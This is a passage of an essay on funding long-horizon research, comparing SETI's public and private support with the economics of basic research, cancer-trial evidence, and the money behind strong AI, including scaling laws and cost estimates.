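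Congress and NASA also became more open to SETI, partly because astronomers were finding so many planets. In 2018 a House bill proposed $10 million a year for two years to look for technosignatures, meaning signs of technology beyond Earth, such as radio signals or industrial pollution. The push came largely from Lamar Smith, a Texas congressman who was about to retire. A later House spending bill contained a similar instruction, but the Senate's version did not. At a workshop that September, Michael New of NASA said the agency had no ban on SETI but had preferred to leave the searches to private groups. He promised to say in future calls for proposals that the subject was not taboo.

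Milner's ten-year funding commitment is over, and it is unclear how much more he will spend. Breakthrough Listen is still active, although Supercluster's *What Has SETI's Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?* describes it in the past tense. The project has been headquartered at Oxford since 2023, and in 2026 it funded five new telescope installations in Africa, as Molteno reports in *Breakthrough Listen Africa Programme 2026. Funded Proposals*. In November it was working with the SETI Institute to bring AI agents into the daily search (Cowing, 2026, *Agentic AI Joins the Search for Extraterrestrial Signals*).

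The SETI Institute is doing better than in 2011. It has used the Allen array for its largest campaign so far, which Cowing (2026) describes in *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point*. In June it also awarded $1 million of its own money to ten projects on subjects including life on Venus and whale communication (SETI Institute, 2026).

NASA says it is still very interested in technosignatures, but federal funding for research on extraterrestrial intelligence is nearly zero, according to a paper co-written by the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb and quoted in Telescoper's *Harvard Astronomer Latest!* (2025). The paper contrasted this with the more than $10 billion planned over two decades for a telescope to study habitable planets. One of the blog's readers replied that moving money to SETI was the last thing NASA needed while it faced massive cuts. Congress rejected almost all of those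 cuts for 2026, but the White House has asked for a 46% cut to NASA science in 2027, according to The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science Action Hub*. A new SETI programme would have to compete for money with missions at risk of cancellation.

### Should taxpayers pay for what donors want?

Kevin Kelly, a former Senate aide, dismissed the claim that SETI would not happen without Congress. Project Phoenix had gone ahead on private money, and he questioned why taxpayers should contribute. Oliver replied that each taxpayer was saving only about eight cents a year. But any small programme can make that argument, and Congress funds thousands of them. Marcia Smith said that people who would gladly give a dollar to SETI might change their minds if the same dollar could keep the heating on for someone who could not pay the bill.

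Donors have done more than SETI's supporters predicted in 1993. NASA's ten-year plan would have cost roughly $165 million in 2015 prices, and Milner's pledge was about 60% of that, but it came twenty-two years later. Donors also continued the search of nearby stars but not the sky survey, and they funded less than an eighth of the planned Allen array.

Private searches also rely on public telescopes. Milner paid for observing time at Green Bank and Parkes, but governments had paid for all of Green Bank and about half of Parkes, and both were short of money at the time. If every government left radio astronomy to donors, $2 million a year would buy much less. This is a good argument for funding telescopes that many kinds of astronomer can use, but a weaker one for a separate SETI programme, since a donor can pay for a SETI search on an existing telescope.

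Wright also points to by-products, including better radio instruments and the discovery of natural objects that astronomers first suspected of being artificial. The instruments are a real benefit, but pulsars, his best-known example of such objects, are weaker evidence for his case. Radio astronomers who weren't doing SETI discovered them and only jokingly called them "little green men".

Besides a dedicated programme, Wright suggested letting SETI researchers compete with other astrobiologists for the same grants. This is the most modest request and the easiest to defend, because it would cost taxpayers nothing extra and would give young researchers a second source of money when a donor loses interest. But it would not protect them from reviewers who prefer safer projects, which is why Tarter wanted a continuing stream of funding.

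### How far early AI research was a similar case

In 2010, research aimed at strong AI had much in common with SETI. Nobody could give the odds of success or a date for either, and both depended heavily on a few committed patrons. Young scientists risked their reputations by working on either. AI, like SETI, had also been through sharp funding cuts. The argument for giving SETI a small, protected share of funding therefore largely applied to strong AI too.

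Unlike a SETI search, AI research can earn money when it is only partly finished. Customers will pay for a machine that does a small part of people's intellectual work, such as translating a letter or finding a fault in a program, and that income helps fund the next machine. A SETI survey that has covered a tenth of the sky has produced a list of places where nobody was transmitting above a certain strength, which is useful science but not something customers will pay for. Geoff Marcy, an astronomer who helped to launch Breakthrough Listen, wanted the project to state those limits in watts so that later searchers would know what it had ruled out.

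Even if a search succeeded completely, its results would be hard to sell, because the protocol that most SETI researchers have endorsed calls for them to share data on a possible signal widely so that others can check it. Whoever paid for the search would get the fame but not exclusive use of the knowledge.

AI researchers can see whether this year's system does better than last year's, and more money can help them improve it. SETI researchers can count the stars they have observed, but they cannot tell whether they are getting closer to finding a signal. More money lets them search further but does not affect whether there is a signal to find. Tarter compared the search so far to examining one glass of water from the ocean and finding no fish.

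SETI and strong AI research also differ in risk. A search that only listens is very unlikely to hurt anyone, so its supporters need to justify little more than the cost. People who wanted a protected share of funding for strong AI were asking others to accept some of the danger as well as the cost.

Companies now pay for most research on making AI more capable, so that research no longer needs a protected share of funding. The SETI argument is a better fit for work that has no customer, such as an approach to AI that every company has given up on, or research on preventing a catastrophe that may never come. In the mid-2010s, Yuri Milner was promising SETI slightly more each year than the whole field of AI safety spent.

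## Private or public money for research with no near payoff

When Congress stopped funding SETI in 1993, donors kept part of the search going. Some economists think most research could be privately funded. They argue that investors and donors should choose projects more carefully than officials do because they risk their own money, and that some will wait a long time for a result. Other economists think markets provide too little money for research, especially when the payoff is distant, and that taxpayers have to make up the difference.

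Strong AI is a useful test of both views. In 2018 a panel of technology investors agreed that it was too far off for investors like them to fund, but private money then paid for most of the work.

### Why a company may turn down a good project

The case for public funding owes most to two American economists, Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow. Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959. Arrow's "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962) gave three reasons to expect companies to do too little research.

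One reason private investors underfund research with no near payoff is risk. Nobody can predict what research will find, and investors avoid risks they cannot pass on. Insurance would not solve this, because a company insured against failure would have less reason to succeed. Another reason is that companies struggle to capture the full value of their discoveries. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Patents help, but using a discovery reveals part of it, and employees who change jobs take what they know with them.

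Arrow's remaining reason is that knowledge costs no more to produce if a million people use it than if one does. Ideally everyone would have it for free, but then nobody would earn anything by producing it. A company that charges for it earns something but excludes people who would have benefited.

Arrow expected the shortfall in private funding to be worst in basic research, whose results are mostly useful for further research. Suppose one laboratory discovers that a metal resists heat, and this prompts another to test related metals. The first contributed to whatever the second finds, but no patent office could work out how much it is owed.

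A made-up project shows how these problems combine with delay. It costs $100 million and has a one in five chance of success. Success would bring benefits worth $2 billion, all of them fifteen years from now. The value today is:

value = chance of success × benefit × share captured ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

| Discount rate | Captures all of the benefit | Captures 30% of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
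| 3% a year | $257 million | $77 million |
| 10% a year | $96 million | $29 million |

Society gets all of the benefit and, at a 3% discount rate, should pay $100 million for a project worth $257 million. To a company that captures 30% of the benefit and whose investors want 10% a year, the same project is worth $29 million, so the company turns it down. Either the smaller share or the higher discount rate alone would have been enough for it to decline. A public grant of about $71 million would persuade the company to go ahead, and society would still gain about $157 million, minus the cost of raising the tax.

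Nelson took the existence of basic research in company laboratories as evidence that the public should spend more on it. He reasoned that a company keeps spending on research until the last dollar earns it only a dollar. If outsiders also benefit from that last dollar, society gains more than a dollar and should want more research. He admitted that the proof was not conclusive, because research projects differ and the next one a government pays for may be worse than the last one a company chose.

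### The case for leaving it to investors and donors

In *Innovative Economic Growth*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Kealey and Ricketts (2020) reject Nelson's conclusion. They point out that Britain led the Industrial Revolution and the United States overtook Britain around 1890, while both countries left civilian research to the market and private societies. France and the German states funded research systematically but stayed poorer.

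They explain this by treating research as a "contribution good", something people can use only if they also contribute to it. Much scientific knowledge is hard to learn from a written description, so a company has to do its own research to understand what others have found. It then gains by sharing its findings. If ten companies each share one idea, each pays for one but can choose among 120 combinations of three. In 1909 the British metals manufacturer Gerard Muntz said that anyone who gave away a trade secret would almost certainly learn a dozen in exchange. A later survey found that ten of eleven American steel companies regularly swapped proprietary information.

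The history is weak evidence, because Britain and America differed from their rivals in much besides research policy. Their governments also paid for more than the argument implies. Congress funded Samuel Morse's first long telegraph line in 1843 and agricultural research stations from 1887. Companies clearly do share research, but steelmakers mostly shared improvements to plants that already earned money. Sharing therefore better explains why companies do research at all than why one would wait fifteen years for a result. Kealey and Ricketts accept that markets will neglect some subjects, such as rare diseases, and that their model does not prove that markets fund the right amount of research.

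They argue more convincingly that officials may be bad at finding the projects that companies miss. Arrow shared this worry and cited a colleague, Charles Hitch, who thought governments were biased against risky inventions and centralised too much. Arrow also saw that a large corporation with many small projects could act as its own insurer, since a few successes would pay for the failures.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of the 1959 paper but thought it oversimplified uncertainty. In many cases nobody had imagined the path that research eventually took, so nobody could have assigned it a probability. Nelson had also come to dislike describing universities as a fix for market failure, because universities have their own ways of working and much of technology depends on them. If nobody can foresee the path, the hypothetical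 project above is too simple and neither officials nor investors can reliably pick winners, so the best protection is to have many funders who disagree with each other.

### Evidence from cancer trials

Research that companies decide against is hard to measure because they leave no record of it. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2013) found a way to measure it for cancer drugs. A company usually has to show regulators that a new cancer drug helps patients live longer. This takes much longer if most patients would survive for a decade without the drug than if most would die within a year or two. A company funded a 3-year trial in men with advanced prostate cancer, while the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in men whose prostate cancer had not spread.

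Budish and colleagues matched a register of trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, each defined by the type of cancer and how far it had spread.

| Patients in the trials | Share who survive five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | very low | over 17,000 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | about 10% | nearly 12,000 |
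| Cancer that has spread nearby | about 50% | around 10,000 |
| Cancer that has not spread | about 70% | just over 6,000 |
| People without cancer, to prevent it | – | fewer than 500 |

Across the 201 groups, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients, or for the years of life lost to each cancer, made little difference.

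Early cancers might simply be harder to treat with drugs, so the researchers looked for cases in which patients live long but trials are short. Leukaemias and lymphomas fit because regulators accept surrogate endpoints, measures such as blood counts that stand in for survival, as early evidence that a drug works. Among these blood cancers, the number of trials did not fall as survival rose. The deadliest blood cancers, for which trials would be short anyway, had about as many trials as other deadly cancers, so blood cancers were not just easier to study. This is good evidence that the delay itself discourages researchers.

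Society also benefits more from a quick cure than a slow one, so some preference for short trials is sensible. To test whether companies favor short trials too strongly, Budish and colleagues compared them with public funders. A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. The paper describes the private decline as about 35% larger, but that figure divides the difference by the private decline. Relative to the public decline, the private one is about 50% larger. Public money paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years.

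The comparison is limited because the register does not name a sponsor for about half of the trials. Public funders may also deliberately support what companies neglect, which would make companies look more impatient than they are. Nor can the study separate impatience from the effect of patents. A US patent lasts 20 years, usually counted from the time of invention, so a long trial uses up much of it. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) notes that even a patient company would hesitate over a drug with little patent life left. Patents matter much less to AI companies, so only the part of the difference due to impatience should apply to them.

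The losses from delay appear to be large. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because most cancers lack the quick trials that blood cancers have. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss comes to $89 billion, with a plausible range of $7 billion to $172 billion. Only part of this loss is due to the bias in private research, because shorter trials would help even if companies were perfectly patient.

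### The investors who expected governments to pay for AGI

Panelists at a 2018 conference in Prague on human-level AI agreed that investors want their money back, with a profit, in five to ten years at most, according to Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest*. One panelist said AGI was too uncertain even for companies like Google and IBM. The panel wanted governments to pay until the goal was close enough for private investors to take over. Nobody on the panel could say how governments should fund the research, although some suggested giving public money to private managers such as themselves.

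The panel described investors fairly well but misjudged the technology. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following year, after OpenAI, originally a charity, created an arm that could pay investors a return. Systems well short of strong AI turned out to be useful, so nobody had to wait more than ten years for something to sell. ChatGPT came out in 2022, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

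For an investor, chatbot revenue serves as an early sign of progress, long before anyone knows whether strong AI is achievable. Blood counts serve a similar purpose in leukaemia trials. Such early signs can mislead, because a chatbot can win customers without bringing strong AI closer, just as a drug can improve a patient's blood count without lengthening their life.

Investors also accept heavy losses. Anthropic expected its loss for 2025 to exceed its revenue, and it still made an operating loss of $567 million in its $17 billion quarter. A venture capital fund can tolerate such losses because it spreads its money over many companies and expects one or two to pay for the rest. Google could pay for DeepMind's research out of its advertising profits, which made it the kind of self-insuring corporation that Arrow had in mind.

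Rivalry also gave companies a reason to invest. Arrow showed that a protected monopoly has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopoly already earns. Suppose a company makes $50 billion a year from web search and could make $60 billion from an AI assistant that replaces it. The company would gain $10 billion a year, while a newcomer would gain all $60 billion. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, but OpenAI turned it into the first hugely popular chatbot. Once a newcomer threatens to take away the older company's $50 billion, the older company has as much reason to invest as its challenger.

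The transformer also fits Arrow's argument about appropriability, since Google paid for the research and its competitors built businesses on the published result. Google could afford this because many of its own products could use the method. Nelson had likewise argued in 1959 that a company that makes many things has a better chance of using whatever its basic research turns up. His example was DuPont, whose research on large molecules unexpectedly led to nylon.

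### Start-ups with nothing to sell

Investors also back companies that have no useful products, so products alone cannot explain their investments. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 solely to build a safe superintelligence. The company had no revenue and no plans to sell anything soon, but it had raised $7 billion by July 2026, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026). That is about $210 million for each of the 33 people LinkedIn listed as working there.

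Nvidia then took a stake in the company, reportedly for another $5 billion. Safe Superintelligence said the investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be near.

Two other start-ups are pursuing methods that the biggest companies do not prioritize. Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta for about twelve years, has $1.03 billion for one of them, AMI Labs. It is working on "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes papers from LeCun's circle that gave the approach better mathematical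 support but found current models still brittle. In September an AMI Labs executive said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

David Silver left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, calls this Europe's largest first funding round. By September the company had recruited six senior people, four of them Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind.

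These sums are strong evidence that private investors will sometimes pay for research without a product. They are weaker evidence that investors have become patient, because an investor can sell their stake long before the research is finished. Safe Superintelligence's valuation rose from $5 billion in September 2024 to about $30 billion in 2025, so its first backers had a large paper profit on a company that had sold nothing. World Labs, another start-up working on world models, did have an early product, but its backers did not have to wait for that product to succeed. The company began in 2024 and agreed in September 2026 to join the chipmaker AMD, in a deal that World Labs (2026) expects to close by the end of the year. Nvidia gains whenever an AI company needs more chips, whether or not that company's own ideas work.

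The founders were also famous before they asked for money, and they became experts partly at public expense. Sutskever earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto and Silver at the University of Alberta, both public universities. LeCun also trained at public institutions, although he did his best-known early work at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. Investors could judge these people by decades of published work, much of it funded by taxpayers, while a graduate student with an equally good idea has no such record.

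### What governments spend on AI

Civilian research budgets are small by comparison. In the mid-2020s the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of academic computer science in the US, said it was spending more than $700 million a year on AI. Its total budget for all fields of science and engineering is roughly $9 billion a year, about as much as Safe Superintelligence, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence had together raised before Nvidia's investment.

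Modern AI research also needs computing power that few universities can afford. In 2023 a federal task force proposed a shared national system, the National AI Research Resource, that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Nvidia's reported investment in Safe Superintelligence is almost twice that amount. The national system's pilot, which began in 2024, was much smaller than the proposal and relied partly on computing time and software that companies donated.

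Denford, Dawson and Desouza report a far larger figure for public spending in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Brookings, 2026). They found 1,743 new federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI, with a "potential value" of $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of that value, while the Department of Health and Human Services had $138 million and NASA $45 million.

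Potential value is the most the government could pay if it placed every order and took up every option the contracts allow. Agencies had committed only $7.2 billion, or 8% of the total, a little under $3 billion a year. Much of that is not research, because any contract that mentions AI counts, including one for ordinary software. The count also leaves out research grants to universities, which are not contracts. It therefore shows a lot about the military as a customer but very little about how much the government spends on long-horizon research.

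### What private money still leaves out

Investors will fund an unfashionable route to strong AI if someone famous champions it and it might one day support a huge company, as they did with AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence. In 2018 one could still have argued that the market would neglect all such routes. Investors have much less reason to back an unknown researcher, or a method that would be valuable to everyone but easy to copy. Almost all current AI depends on neural networks, which were out of favour in the early 2000s. A Canadian institute supported largely by government was one of the funders that kept research on them going.

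Arrow thought that variety mattered most at the start of a field, when nobody can tell which line of work is best, and that funders should drop the weaker ones only as evidence comes in. Private funding tends instead to concentrate on similar projects. Marian Gazdik, one of the panelists in Prague, compared investors to sheep who wait for someone else to make the first big move. Several start-ups with similar plans can raise billions in the same year while one with a different idea gets nothing.

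Companies also have less reason to publish now that there is so much money to lose. OpenAI withheld the size and design of GPT-4 when it released the model in 2023. ClawBeat reports that the makers of world models are so secretive that even a company selling them data has little idea what they will do with it. This is a problem for Kealey and Ricketts's theory that companies share in order to learn from others. They would answer that secrecy cannot last because a secretive company loses access to its rivals' ideas. Some knowledge still spreads when researchers change jobs, as Silver's recruits did, but people outside the companies cannot check it or build on it.

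Nelson worried that secrecy and patents would let a few owners decide who could work on the next step, and so preferred basic research in universities and public laboratories, which normally publish what they find. In AI, however, a university that publishes everything may still be unable to test its ideas on a large model. Suppose a professor has a grant of $200,000 a year and an advanced chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent. The whole grant would keep nine chips running year-round and leave nothing for students. Companies do lend academics computing time, but a researcher who wants to show that a company's model is unsafe, or that its approach is mistaken, should not have to depend on that company's generosity. Safety research, which companies also underfund, has the same problem.

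Britain is investing public money alongside private investors in Ineffable Intelligence, through its Sovereign AI Fund and the state-owned British Business Bank, according to *Sovereign AI Fund Backs Ineffable Intelligence* (Jenkins-Smalley, 2026). Taxpayers will share in the profits if Silver succeeds, and the investment may help keep the company in London. But a start-up that has already raised $1.1 billion is unlikely to suffer from the underfunding that Nelson and Arrow described. By their reasoning, the same money would probably do more good in a university laboratory that would test similar methods and publish the results.

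## How much money strong AI needs, and whether more brings it sooner

Anyone who calls strong AI underfunded is comparing its budget with some idea of what it would cost. In 2009 Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Tennessee, put the cost at $10 million to $15 million. Within a decade, OpenAI's leaders were talking about billions of dollars a year.

### From a team of 33 to billions a year

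In 2010, Ben Goertzel complained that society spent more on chocolate than on strong AI. The same year, he published a detailed budget for an "AGI toddler", a program controlling a robot or a virtual body that could, for example, build something surprising out of blocks when asked. People would then teach it and develop it further.

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| AI development | 10 |
| Infrastructure programming | 5 |
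| Robotics | 5 |
| Virtual worlds | 5 |
| System administration, testing, project management and documentation | 5 |
| Goertzel, a co-leader and a business manager | 3 |
| Total | 33 |

The staff would cost $4.3 million a year at $130,000 each, including overheads. Goertzel rounded this up to $5 million to cover computers and an office, and allowed five years, for a total of $25 million. Hiring mainly in Brazil or China would cut the total to $10-13 million, and Silicon Valley salaries would raise it to $35 million.

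Goertzel's budget left about $700,000 a year, or 14%, for everything except people. He thought existing computers were good enough and that he already had a workable design, so what he lacked was programmers. By contrast, Anthropic spent about 70% of its money on computing in 2025.

His own career gives some reason to doubt this. Between 1998 and 2001 his company Webmind had a research team of 45 people, more than he was asking for in 2010, and it did not produce toddler-level AI. In December 2017 SingularityNET, which he had co-founded, raised $36 million by selling digital tokens, although only part of that went to research on strong AI. According to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020), he still named lack of funding as a main obstacle and thought OpenAI and DeepMind were wasting their resources on "intellectual dead ends".

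A participant in a 2009 conference on AGI guessed much higher in the blog post *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). The participant thought the right people would need ten years and well under $500 million to build strong AI. But a government could not know who the right people were, so it should expect to pay $2 billion to $4 billion, at least four times as much. It would start several teams on $10 million to $30 million each and gradually move the money to those with the best results.

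OpenAI's founders planned to raise $100 million when they started in late 2015. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless". OpenAI (2024) says it raised, as a non-profit, less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. In early 2017, its leaders began to calculate how much computing strong AI might require, and they concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year.

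OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it had an obvious reason to show that it could not have survived on donations. But Musk had written much the same in a December 2018 email: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In March 2019, when it had about 100 staff, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions in computing and people. That October, Sam Altman said it would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Fortune, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, 2019). By then Microsoft had promised the first $1 billion, for a partnership that OpenAI said would build computing systems able to "scale to AGI".

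| Year | Whose figure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Arel | $10 million to $15 million |
| 2010 | Goertzel | $25 million over five years |
| 2010 | Conference participant | $2 billion to $4 billion over ten years |
| 2015 | OpenAI's founders | $100 million to be raised |
| 2017 | OpenAI's leaders | billions of dollars a year |
| 2025 | Anthropic, actual research spending | $4.1 billion to $7 billion in the year |

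Most of these figures were also requests for money, and people tend to ask for what their listeners can afford. Goertzel hoped to persuade a rich individual, while OpenAI was courting large companies. But Anthropic's figure is actual spending, and it is at least 800 times Goertzel's yearly budget.

Repeating somebody else's success costs far less. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, little more than one year of Goertzel's budget. The figure leaves out salaries and failed experiments, and DeepSeek could learn from what other companies had published. Much of the cost of a new technology comes from finding out what to build, and nobody can itemise that cost in advance.

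### What researchers expected from $100 billion a year

Researchers working on strong AI in 2009 mostly doubted that a huge budget would help. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people who attended AGI-09, a conference on strong AI in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and 17 of the 21 were doing AI research.

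Survey respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing for human in conversation (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third grader, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing people. They gave dates at several levels of confidence, then said how those dates would change if research on strong AI received $100 billion a year.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) reports that the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. When respondents imagined extra funding, these dates changed by only a few years. However, because of a misprint, some respondents imagined $1 billion instead of $100 billion. With so few respondents and two such different sums, the size of the change means little, though the written comments also suggest that the effect is small.

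Respondents' answers also varied widely around the average. In another post called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Elhefnawy (2010) counted fifteen who expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, but noted that a significant share answered "never" to some questions, especially the one about superhuman AI. *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, by destinyland, reports that seven expected AI to produce Nobel-quality work within twenty years, and that five of those expected superhuman AI along with it.

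*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the respondents' reasons. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. One said new tools had to grow out of older ones, which would take time even in a crash programme. Several thought massive funding would slow research because scholars would turn to administration and making money. They preferred modest grants for many groups with different approaches, and pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project as a well-funded programme that failed after pursuing a single idea.

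Goertzel and colleagues considered these doubts sincere because they thought the respondents stood to gain most from a bigger budget. But a programme costing $100 billion a year might well have gone to large companies and national laboratories, while many modest grants would have suited doctoral students and small independent groups well. AI Impacts also points out that people who attend a conference on strong AI are likely to be unusually optimistic about when it will arrive.

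Their forecast of the Turing test has held up reasonably well. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, found that judges who had to choose between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a real person after five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. This result does not quite settle whether the forecast was right, because the survey's organisers had encouraged respondents who asked to think of a harder, one-hour version.

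The respondents were less accurate about methods. A strong majority favoured combining many approaches, and probability theory was the most popular single approach. The models that later passed the test came mainly from one approach, training very large neural networks on text. The respondents were right that a few researchers could make the difference, since eight people wrote the 2017 paper on the transformer. But once developers had that design, spending more money improved their models far more reliably than anyone at the conference had expected.

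### What made the return on money predictable

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University showed that a language model's loss, the prediction error behind perplexity, falls smoothly as developers enlarge the model, the text it learns from and the computing used to train it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to separate the effect of size from that of text. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the resulting formula in 2024:

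loss = 1.817 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. The loss cannot fall below 1.817, because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

Suppose a developer trains a model on twenty tokens per parameter, using chips that each rent for $2.50 an hour and do 400 trillion useful operations a second.

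| Parameters | Tokens | Cost of the training run | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | $210 | 2.53 | 12.5 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | $21,000 | 2.13 | 8.4 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | $2.1 million | 1.95 | 7.1 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | $210 million | 1.88 | 6.5 |

Each model costs a hundred times as much as the one before, and each improvement is smaller than the last. But the developer can train the two small models for the price of a used car and use them to forecast how well the $210 million model will perform. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss this way, from test runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing.

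Goertzel had no scaling formula to show donors in 2010. He had a 900-page book about his design, and he expected any donor who consulted a local professor to hear that human-level AI was centuries away. He wanted to build a demonstration that would change people's minds, as Sputnik had about spaceflight, but he needed funding to build it. A developer with a scaling formula can start with a cheap experiment and ask for more money each time the formula's forecast proves correct.

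The general relation has held up better than the details. Kaplan's version led developers to build models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues showed this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model trained with about the same amount of computing.

Text is also running short. If the table had a fifth row, its training run would cost $21 billion and need 200 trillion tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text.

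A more serious limitation is that the formula predicts only loss, while funders want to buy abilities. Developers can forecast some test scores in the same way, but others improve suddenly or depend on later training. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that its o1 model solved more problems with more computing for trial-and-error training, and also when it spent longer on each answer. This gave investors another curve to follow just as progress along the original one was becoming expensive. They can use the curves to forecast what the next billion dollars will buy, but not the total cost of strong AI, because neither curve shows how low the loss or how high the score must be for a model to qualify.

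### What more money buys now

In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated what the United States could achieve with an "AI Manhattan Project". It assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, the share of the economy that went to NASA at the height of Apollo. A fifth of the money would go on things other than hardware, and each dollar would buy 30% more computing each year. The project would then use all its chips for a single training run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds), at 40% of their top speed, in a number format that doubles that speed:

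0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

A separate calculation based on Nvidia's sales gave 3 × 10^29 operations. Epoch AI's final estimate was 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. The training run would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants in 2027.

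Most of the gain would come from the government pooling chips that American companies were going to buy anyway, and using them on one model. The assumed $244 billion a year was about what those companies would spend on Nvidia's AI hardware if sales kept growing. Epoch AI thinks that pooling alone would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. The four biggest builders of data centres now plan to spend three times the assumed sum in 2026, but they still divide it among rival projects and paying customers.

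Two years' progress in computing may also bring less than two years' progress towards strong AI. Developers test each increase in scale with smaller runs, which take time no matter how many chips they own. Epoch AI suggests this is one reason GPT-4.5 took more time and much more human effort than OpenAI expected.

Alphabet raised its forecast of capital spending for 2026 while Google was training Gemini 4, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. One version, Gemini 4 Argon, then scored above Google's usual trend on an internal index of ability. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing and more organisational investment. This supports the view that money helps, but Google has not separated the two factors, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from computing.

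Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that AI has automated parts of the company's research but has not significantly accelerated it as a whole. If people still have to choose the ideas and check the results, their time will partly limit how much extra chips speed up the work.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found instead that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted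 most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

If METR is right, one of the objections from 2009 is getting weaker. At the time, a funder could not increase the small number of people capable of a breakthrough, but a company whose models do good research can get more of it by renting more chips. Google's experience suggests that this is not yet true everywhere.

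Even on generous assumptions, another billion dollars makes little difference now. Suppose that progress depends only on computing, that developers' computing grows fourfold each year, and that $1 billion adds a thousandth to it, in line with its share of worldwide AI capital spending. Developers would then reach every level sooner by:

ln(1.001) ÷ ln(4) years ≈ 6 hours

If strong AI is worth $10 trillion a year, getting it six hours sooner would repay the billion dollars spent, but it would have to come nearly nine hours sooner to beat a good health or climate project. The time saved is probably less than six hours, because chips are scarce and a new buyer partly takes them from others by outbidding them.

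### Would $25 million or $1 billion have helped in 2010?

Giving Goertzel his $25 million in 2010 would probably not have brought strong AI any closer. The systems that have since come nearest to it owe little to his design, and he had already tried a larger team.

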